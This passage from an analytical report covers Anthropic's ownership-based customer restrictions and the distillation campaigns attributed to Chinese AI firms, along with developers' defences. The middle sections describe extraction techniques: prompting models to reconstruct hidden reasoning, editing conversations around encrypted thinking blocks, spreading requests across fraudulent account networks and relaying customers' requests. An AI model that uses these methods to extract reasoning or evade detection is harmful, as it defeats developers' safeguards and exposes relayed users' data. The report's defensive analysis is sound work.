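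Multiplying is sometimes the stricter method. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 40 percent of a firm directly, and 30 percent of a second company that owns another 40 percent of the firm. Multiplying gives 40 + 12 = 52 percent, which is above the threshold. Following majorities gives only 40 percent, because a 30 percent stake doesn't control the second company. If Anthropic's staff have no fixed method, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

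The result in the first example could also depend on where the holding company is headquartered. If the holding company has no staff in Singapore and its directors run it from Shenzhen, Anthropic could treat it as headquartered in China. The operating firm would then be 70 percent owned by a company in an unsupported region and ineligible under both methods.

### Half shares and special votes

A joint venture split equally between a German carmaker and a Chinese battery maker passes the numerical test because the Chinese stake is not more than 50 percent. It probably passes the control test too if neither partner can outvote the other, because the Chinese partner can block decisions but can't force them through. That changes if the Chinese partner appoints a chair who has a casting vote, but such a term is usually in a shareholders' agreement that outsiders never see. If a Russian company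 owned the German carmaker's half instead, the two stakes would presumably be added together to make 100 percent, since Anthropic refers to owning "companies" in the plural.

An investor can also control a company while owning far less of it than the ownership threshold. If a Chinese investor owns 20 percent of a company's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, the investor has 200 of every 280 votes, or about 71 percent. Anthropic's broader wording seems to cover this case, but Anthropic can apply it only if it finds out about the votes. Contracts can also give control without any shares, for instance through a loan that lets the lender replace the board.

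Anthropic shows how far votes and ownership can diverge. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to issue a single share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no economic rights, to a company organised by its co-founders. Even that majority won't determine who controls Anthropic, because a separate trust generally has the power to elect the directors who will make up most of the board. Anyone applying an ownership rule to a company with this structure would have to read its charter, because a list of shareholders and percentages would be misleading.

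### Sanctions and export controls

American regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that the Treasury's 50 percent rule extends blocking sanctions to any entity in which sanctioned parties hold a combined stake of 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. A half-owned joint venture would therefore fall under the Treasury's rule but not Anthropic's numerical test. The Treasury's rule counts ownership and not control, so it wouldn't cover the investor with 20 percent of the shares and 71 percent of the votes. It also applies to owners on the Treasury's sanctions list, while Anthropic's applies to every owner based in a restricted country.

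The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, adopted a similar test in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The law firm Baker McKenzie considered it more expansive than the Treasury's rule, because BIS would apply to a company the strictest licensing requirement that any of its listed shareholders faced. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. BIS filed a notice days before the deadline, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. Kharon's guide still describes the rule as not yet in effect, so the suspension has probably continued. Even if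 the rule returned, it would matter little for APIs as long as the Commerce Department doesn't count answering a request as an export.

### Finding out who owns a customer

A business check establishes that a company exists, but the developer needs other evidence to learn who owns it. That evidence could come from company registries, the customer or commercial databases.

Registries differ in how much they disclose about ownership. Britain publishes the names of people with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, but Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, publishes no list of shareholders. A registry usually shows only the next owner up, so the reviewer has to repeat the search for that owner, possibly in another country and another language. In the Shenzhen example, two searches in Singapore's registry should be enough. The search stops at any company registered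 in a place that keeps shareholders private. Registries can also list a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf.

Asking customers who owns or controls them takes little effort and can reveal voting agreements and contracts that no registry records. Anthropic's commercial terms already require customers to comply with the Supported Regions Policy, so a firm that breaks the ownership rule breaches its contract even if nobody asked about its owners. A direct question would still help, because a customer who gave a false answer couldn't claim to have overlooked the policy. But some customers will lie, and some honest ones don't know the answer. A start-up may know that an investment fund owns a quarter of it without knowing whose money is in the fund.

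Companies such as Kharon and Sayari collect registry records and other filings and link them across borders. Sayari's *The BIS Affiliates Rule (50% Rule) Is Suspended* warns about subsidiaries that belong to restricted companies but don't appear on any watchlist. Sayari sells data for finding them, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But the law firm Fenwick also reported that the Affiliates Rule had caused difficulties for businesses without ready access to ownership information. The databases depend on the quality of the underlying records, so they tend to be weakest on small, new and private companies.

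All three sources go out of date. A firm that is independent when it opens its account may have a Chinese majority owner a year later.

The developer also has to decide what to do when it can't tell who owns a customer. According to JD Supra, BIS's Affiliates Rule required an exporter to get a licence if it knew a party had a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of the stake. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover this situation.

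Checking the ownership of every customer would take a lot of staff time. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working for a year. Anthropic could avoid most of this work by reviewing only its largest accounts and those with some sign of a link to an unsupported region. A subsidiary with a small account and no such sign would go unnoticed, but it would also be using Claude relatively little.

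### How well Anthropic enforces it

Anthropic hasn't published a list or count of the firms it cut off under the rule. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that could be affected, but this doesn't show that any of them lost an account.

The best evidence about enforcement is a Financial Times report from July 2026, ten months after the rule began. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, the report found that staff at ByteDance and Ant, the Chinese payments company, could still use Claude, allegedly through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, virtual private networks and account workarounds. This breached Anthropic's terms but reportedly not the law. Anthropic replied that it was expanding its detection systems and shutting down such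 accounts globally.

Anthropic wrote the rule to close the gap left by foreign subsidiaries, so the report is a fairly serious sign of weak enforcement. It can't show how much the rule reduced use by Chinese-owned firms, because nobody has published usage figures from before and after the rule took effect.

The rule is difficult to enforce partly because it also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised intermediaries. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

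The 2026 identity checks were also a poor way to find Chinese-owned companies. EconoTimes reports that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported area can trigger a check, but a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might do neither.

Anthropic has also told investors that tighter enforcement could affect its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). This suggests it expects to find more customers its rules exclude, though prospectuses routinely list a wide range of risks.

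### Other developers

Nicholas Cook, the lawyer who spoke to AFP, called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company, and expected it to raise the question of whether others would follow. None appears to have done so by July 2026, when Anthropic told the Financial Times it was the only frontier company with such a rule. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's list of supported countries, which restricts where people may use or offer its services and does not restrict customers by ownership.

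A Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic refuses may therefore be able to buy a comparable model from OpenAI, unless OpenAI refuses it for another reason. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic executive acknowledged the company would probably lose some business to competitors. On its own, Anthropic can make it harder for Chinese-owned firms to copy Claude, but it can't keep frontier models in general away from them unless its rivals adopt a similar rule.

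The US government could require AI companies to exclude customers by ownership. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of future orders or laws that could stop it from serving customers linked to China. Anthropic also warns there that Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models.

### Objections to the rule

A subsidiary that has done nothing wrong can object that Anthropic is punishing it for where its parent is based. Its staff may all be Singaporean, its product may be harmless, and local investors may own 40 percent of it, and they lose access too. Chinese officials have long made a similar complaint about American trade restrictions, saying that Washington stretches the definition of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Anthropic's rule is more open to that complaint than an export control is, because no law required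 it.

Anthropic answers the complaint about punishment with the reason it gave for the rule, which is that Beijing can pressure the parent company whatever the subsidiary's staff want. This is a reasonable reply, since a parent under pressure can replace the subsidiary's managers if they refuse to cooperate.

This argument is a weaker defence of such a broad rule. A company that wants to export a restricted product can apply to the Commerce Department for a licence and argue that its case is harmless. Anthropic mentioned no similar exemption in its announcement, so an excluded furniture maker has no obvious way to argue that it should be treated differently from an AI company. Ownership is also an imperfect guide to which companies are exposed to pressure. A German manufacturer with a large office in Shanghai is not excluded, even though Chinese security law applies to that office and its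 staff may share files with colleagues in Germany who use Claude. The German parent can at least refuse to hand over what it holds in Germany, which a subsidiary with a Chinese parent may not be able to do.

The rule fits its purpose worst in Ukraine. *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Izvestia, reports that Anthropic's policy excludes Crimea and all of the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions, including cities Ukraine still holds. Companies registered or headquartered in the city of Zaporizhzhia are ineligible even if their staff work elsewhere in Ukraine or abroad. If Anthropic applies its ownership test consistently, a Lviv firm majority-owned by a Zaporizhzhia company is also ineligible, although Russia controls neither.

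## How models are copied through API accounts

AI developers have the strongest reason to get around an ownership rule, because they can collect answers and other data from a rival's model to train their own.

### What a copier collects

A language model learns in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, its developer refines it through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good solutions, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts problems and the developer rewards successful attempts. CNAS describes how a stronger model's output can help in both phases.

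The teacher model's answers are the simplest thing to collect. The copier fine-tunes the student model on them, and can have the teacher model write the questions too. Anthropic says the three Chinese companies it accused in February 2026 concentrated on coding, using software tools, and reasoning through multi-step tasks.

Graded judgements are useful in reinforcement learning, which requires scoring the student's attempts. A short program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that a developer needs a highly capable model to judge whether a student has converted an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. A copier can send the student's attempts to the teacher and use its scores as the reward. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. A student trained only on scores never sees the teacher's answers and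 probably won't pick up the teacher's phrasing, so people who look for signs of copying in the student's writing could miss the copying.

The teacher can also remove duplicates and errors from training data the copier already has. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* says that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, used Claude to filter training data and to judge its own models' outputs.

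Reasoning traces are the most prized. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about solving the next problem. The trace contains the method, including the checks and abandoned attempts, so the student can learn to imitate every step. To produce traces independently, a developer would normally have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep what worked. This takes a lot of computing power, and a weak model may never solve the hardest problems. Anthropic adds, based on its own experiments, that reasoning ability carries over to nearly every task, including subjects that hardly appear in the copied material, but it doesn't give the results in the report.

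The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, notes that companies usually hide the full trace for this reason. Copiers try to get the model to write it out anyway. DeepSeek's prompts, for instance, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, independent researchers showed in 2026 that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, though the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

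The Frontier Model Forum stresses that all of these methods have innocent uses. A company testing its own customer-service bot might ask a stronger model to grade the bot's answers and explain the grades.

### 24,000 accounts

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 (about 1 percent) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

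Spread evenly, the exchanges come to about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer working with Claude could send in a morning. Someone looking at one of these accounts alone would have little reason to suspect it. A volume limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many honest customers.

Accounts varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of them, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. By contrast, one network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so many of those accounts may have done very little copying.

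Similarities between the accounts made them detectable. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. One prompt might look harmless on its own, but Anthropic also saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

### What copying costs

By a rough estimate, this is cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, sixteen million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, and ignoring the cost of prompts, Anthropic would charge $640,000.

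The figure of 2,000 tokens is probably too low. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, that the 16 million exchanges represent 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At the same price, they would cost $3 million to $8 million. This would be too high if Lambert's estimate includes the prompts, because developers charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. Copiers may also have paid less than the list price, since Anthropic says that the account networks they use often rely on stolen cards and API keys.

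Even $8 million is small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS says a large training run costs. Raising prices would therefore do little to deter a well-funded copier, who would have more trouble getting enough accounts and keeping them open.

CNAS also uses Lambert's estimate to argue that the copying was large enough to matter. It says that even if the tokens are divided among the three companies, each share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, closer to one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. The argument is much stronger for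 MiniMax, whose share comes to at least 19 times that data.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in September

Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. All of them are Anthropic's own counts.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
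| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |

There is no count for the seventh company, SenseTime, either. Anthropic says it bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so closing its accounts would not have stopped it from getting them.

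The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Copying probably increased, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and the figures don't show how much of the rise came from each. DeepSeek's increase is the hardest to explain by detection alone, because Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to it in two weeks of July as in the entire February report.

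Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured. Anthropic says the campaign collected reasoning traces to train Alibaba's Qwen models and, at its peak, generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, enough to make the accounts stand out.

Moonshot's traffic was much harder to detect. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or between five and six per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, which Anthropic supports, so a country check would probably not have blocked them.

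Relaying also avoids the patterns that exposed the earlier campaigns. Real customers ask about many things in their own words, so their requests don't repeat the same prompt thousands of times. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training. That would have given Moonshot training data based on realistic questions.

Anthropic doesn't explain why Moonshot would have relayed requests when it could have served them itself. Moonshot may have been short of computing power. The Insider reported that a shortage forced it to stop accepting new users a few days after it released Kimi K3 in July. But Anthropic doesn't give the dates of the ten-day period, so the shortage and the relaying may be unrelated.

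According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also relayed selected customers' requests to Claude, choosing those from people using coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi reportedly saved its customers' sessions instead and replayed them to Claude later to produce training data, without showing the customers Claude's answers.

These practices harmed the customers as well as Anthropic. Customers gave one company names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, and the relayed requests passed them to another company in a different country. Anthropic says one Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with China's army, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. If that is right, Claude was doing surveillance work for a military user who didn't know it was Claude. This is more direct evidence of military use than the academic papers Cheung collected,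 though only Anthropic has seen the requests.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI published a narrower account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The company says it stopped a coordinated attempt, which began in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The people responsible got the information by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

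Tom's Hardware reports that the activity began at a low volume and then surged on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI logged 16,000 requests of one type from more than 4,000 users. That is only about four requests per user, so a single account could reveal little. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI then looked further and found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

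OpenAI attributed a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but said it wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group. It didn't say how many of the 15,000 had a link to Moonshot, so it would be wrong to describe them all as Moonshot accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also didn't say which models the users targeted or how many attempts succeeded.

Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. The July campaign is poor evidence for that, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the surge. The earlier, low-volume requests would have given it about two weeks before the release. If Moonshot collected useful data in July, that data more likely went into a later model.

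### The American government's advisory

In September the US government made its own accusations, which went further than the companies'. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development and say it happened "likely with" the Chinese government's knowledge.

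The agencies also say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3, that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for M2, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for Step 4. They say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models at software engineering and customer-service conversations, among other things.

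Some of these claims can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so only the older GPT models on the list could have contributed to the original R1.

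The agencies may have meant to cover the whole V3 family, with a window that ran to the end of 2025. That would make sense, because DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of both models during the year. The mistake doesn't rule out copying by DeepSeek, but the agencies don't give a source for each model on the list, so readers can't tell which entries are sound.

The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 has a similar problem. According to The Insider, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, first made it in July, citing US government information. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June and suspended it for 18 days, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers before it released K3 on 16 July. It could have used them in a late round of fine-tuning, but it must have done most of K3's training before Fable came out.

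Anthropic's own report doesn't support the claim either. It says the Moonshot requests Anthropic caught went mostly to its Opus models, and that only one of its distillation cases, Zhipu's, involved Fable. Zhipu wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The government may have evidence that Anthropic doesn't, but it hasn't published any.

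### How good the attribution is

It is easier to show that someone is copying a model than to identify who is doing it, and hardest to show that the copied material was used in a particular product.

There is good evidence that large-scale copying happens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described it, and thousands of accounts sending variations of one prompt are hard to explain otherwise. Who is doing the copying is less certain, because the copiers reach the models through intermediaries. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February report "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata, the computers and services the accounts used, and in some cases observations by other companies.

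Those clues differ in strength. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. These links alone might only show that some employees used Claude privately for their work, but private use wouldn't produce 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to the company's public product plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The match with MiniMax's plans is the stronger clue, because any copier would want the best available model.

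Shared infrastructure is the main reason Anthropic might attribute requests to the wrong company. In its September report, Anthropic says that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same intermediaries serve many companies. When companies share a network, the network alone can't show which of them sent a request. Anthropic evidently can tell whose requests are whose in some cases, but it doesn't explain how, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the 151 million exchanges it might have misattributed.

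Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only descriptions of the evidence and one sample prompt that approximates those it saw. It has some good reasons to withhold complete logs, which would expose customers' data and show copiers which clues to remove. It could still let an independent auditor review the records under a confidentiality agreement, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced such a review.

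The companies' claims partly support each other. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have named Moonshot. But their claims are not entirely independent. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data about copying through the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, so a suspicion at one company can influence what the others look for. All three also compete with the companies they accuse.

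Outsiders can examine only the finished models. The Insider reports that soon after Moonshot released K3, people shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude, and that a Redwood Research scientist's statistical analysis found it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Moonshot could have collected it through fake accounts, bought it from a data vendor, or gathered it from the public web, where people post many conversations with Claude.

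Researchers have been cautious about such signs. Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author of the work on recovering hidden reasoning, told The Stack (*Stolen valor*) that what his team saw in Chinese models was consistent with distillation but that "there's no proof". Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

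Proving the link to a product would take much more evidence. CNAS, which supports strong action against copying, says analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and that they have neither the original model nor the data. It argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into copying if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much copying helps. A campaign costs a few million dollars, so even a modest benefit would be worth the price.

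### The denials

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after its release. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the Commerce Ministry's response, which calls the accusation "baseless" and accuses Washington of double standards. The ministry says that distillation is a common, neutral technique and that American developers have themselves distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, objects that the agencies provided no evidence.

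The newspaper's objection is stronger than the ministry's. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills that were copied but don't explain how they know, and the errors in their dates make that omission more serious. The ministry's point about double standards doesn't address the main complaint, that the copiers broke the developers' terms and used fake accounts to hide their identities. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their licences generally allow people to train on their outputs. The ministry also calls the accusation baseless while defending the practice, so it isn't clear whether it denies the copying or only that the copying was wrong.

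The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). This was within a day or so of the accusation, so their silence is weak evidence of anything.

Moonshot had already denied in July that it created K3 through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's later account does not settle the question, because the campaign it describes mostly took place after K3's release.

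The denial also leaves some of the accusations unanswered. Moonshot could have built K3 mainly through its own work and still have collected millions of answers from Claude. The denial doesn't address Anthropic's later claim about relayed requests, and as far as is known, Moonshot hasn't answered that claim publicly. Moonshot is better placed to answer it than the others, because its servers should have records of which model handled each customer's request. It could let an outside auditor compare those records with Anthropic's for the ten days in question.

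## How developers detect and limit copying

A developer can stop a copying campaign by recognising its requests or making the answers less useful to a copier, without having to prove which company is behind it. Developers combine several defences because a well-funded copier can probably get past any one of them. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the leading American companies' layered monitoring for misuse has had "mixed success", and that they have to balance it against ease of use.

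### Linking accounts

Copiers spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so developers look for links between the accounts, mainly shared payment details, coordinated timing and prompts that follow one template.

Shared payment details, similar timing and matching wording can each have an innocent explanation. A firm may pay for its whole staff with one card, people in one city start work at about the same time, and thousands of programmers use the same coding tool, which adds the same instructions to every request. The signs are much stronger evidence together. Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent account has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a campaign's wording, a 1 in 50 chance of matching its timing and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing its payment details. If these were independent, only one innocent account in five million would match on all three. They aren't fully independent,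 because colleagues share a card, office hours and a template, so the developer also has to check whether the accounts belong to an ordinary company.

Anthropic calls the account networks behind many copying campaigns "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one the company bans. Linking accounts to each other lets Anthropic close many of a network's accounts at once. This can also cut off people who bought access from the same reseller but had nothing to do with the copying.

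Linking works less well against relayed customer requests like Moonshot's, and it helps little against a company that buys conversations from a data vendor. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that these purchases are much harder to deal with.

### Recognising extraction requests

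Developers also run classifiers on requests. Anthropic's classifiers look for attempts to get Claude to reveal its full reasoning, directly or indirectly. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, the classifiers have blocked requests to restate earlier reasoning in another form, such as a translation. Anthropic had teams inside and outside the company try to get past the classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

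In a typical two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and a more careful one checks only what the first flags. If the first wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 2 percent of those flags, the two together block 0.1 percent of harmless requests, though neither would be accurate enough alone.

According to KultureGeek, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had this system in October. Anthropic planned to add it to any future model powerful enough to attract copiers, so its weaker models might not have it.

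The classifiers are much less useful against a copier who wants only good answers, because that copier can send a million requests to fix bugs without ever trying to extract the model's reasoning. Stopping that kind of copying depends mainly on linking accounts and limiting volume.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest way to stop people from training on a model's reasoning traces is to hide them. Google showed Gemini's traces at first but soon stopped, probably because it feared distillation, according to the Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini, so honest researchers also lost a resource.

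Hiding the reasoning trace completely is difficult because Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block", which Claude can read but the customer can't. The customer's software sends the block back with the rest of the conversation in its next request. A copier could get Claude to print the reasoning by editing the conversation that came before the block.

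Anthropic's API checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the model) that produced it, and returns an error if any of these has changed. Customers can have the API drop the block instead, so that Claude answers without seeing that reasoning.

Anthropic also ties reasoning to the account that requested it. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Claude can read a thinking block only for the account that created it or a linked account, such as another in the same parent organisation. This makes it harder for copiers to move their transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects honest customers whose transcripts leak, because the reasoning may be private. Anthropic also stops older models with weaker safeguards from reading the newer models' reasoning.

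The check on edited conversations covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. This spared established customers some disruption but left copiers with older accounts unchecked on those four models. The same rules apply to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

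These measures don't hide the answers, which are also worth copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study of how cyber skills pass from a teacher model to a student model. OpenAI's baseline was distillation from what users normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use), and it tested how much more the student learned from the full trace.

### Bans, caps and charges

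Anthropic bans persistent copiers' accounts, caps their usage or bills them for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Caps help even when they don't stop a copier completely, because what a student model learns depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

Anthropic now bills for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, if it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1 percent. KultureGeek reports that the charges began on 24 September. Without a charge, a copier can keep rewording a blocked request for free until it gets through. But the charge probably won't deter a well-funded copier any more than higher prices would, and if a network of accounts uses stolen cards or API keys, the victims may receive the bill.

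Anthropic says these measures cost it revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $20 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $20 million, or less if many were input tokens. A few trillion would be worth tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the roughly $33 billion the company reportedly took in over nine months.

### Altered answers

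A developer could also let the copying continue but spoil the data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) proposes changing the probabilities from which the model picks each token, so that its reasoning traces become much less useful for training another model while it still performs well. A ban immediately alerts the copier that the developer has noticed. Spoiling the data has the advantage that the copier might find out only after training a disappointing model.

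A developer that alters output to hinder copying must either alter everyone's output or know who the copiers are. Changing a model's word choices can make its answers worse, and the methods that hurt the student model most have tended to hurt the teacher model too. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It didn't say whether the safeguards would change the text of answers.

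A milder option is to watermark the model's output by building a faint statistical pattern into its word choices. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the pattern. Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, but outsiders could later test the finished student model for evidence of it. Many existing methods produce enough false alarms that an accused company could plausibly dismiss a match as chance.

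### Anthropic's October results

Anthropic reported its first results on 12 October 2026. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, more specifically describes the number of reasoning tokens extracted as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". These are the same result, since a tenfold drop is 90 percent and a hundredfold drop is 99 percent.

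Anthropic measured this on its own platform, and no outsider has checked it. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some copiers switched to a method its classifiers miss, their tokens would go uncounted and the result would look better than it was. An auditor could test for this by reviewing a random sample of the requests Anthropic judged harmless.

The measure counts only reasoning tokens, so a copier could have kept collecting other useful data, such as ordinary answers or Claude's grades of a student model's work, without affecting it.

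Many exchanges could still get through. If the new defences had cut Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99 percent, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. The upper figure is nearly equal to the total Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

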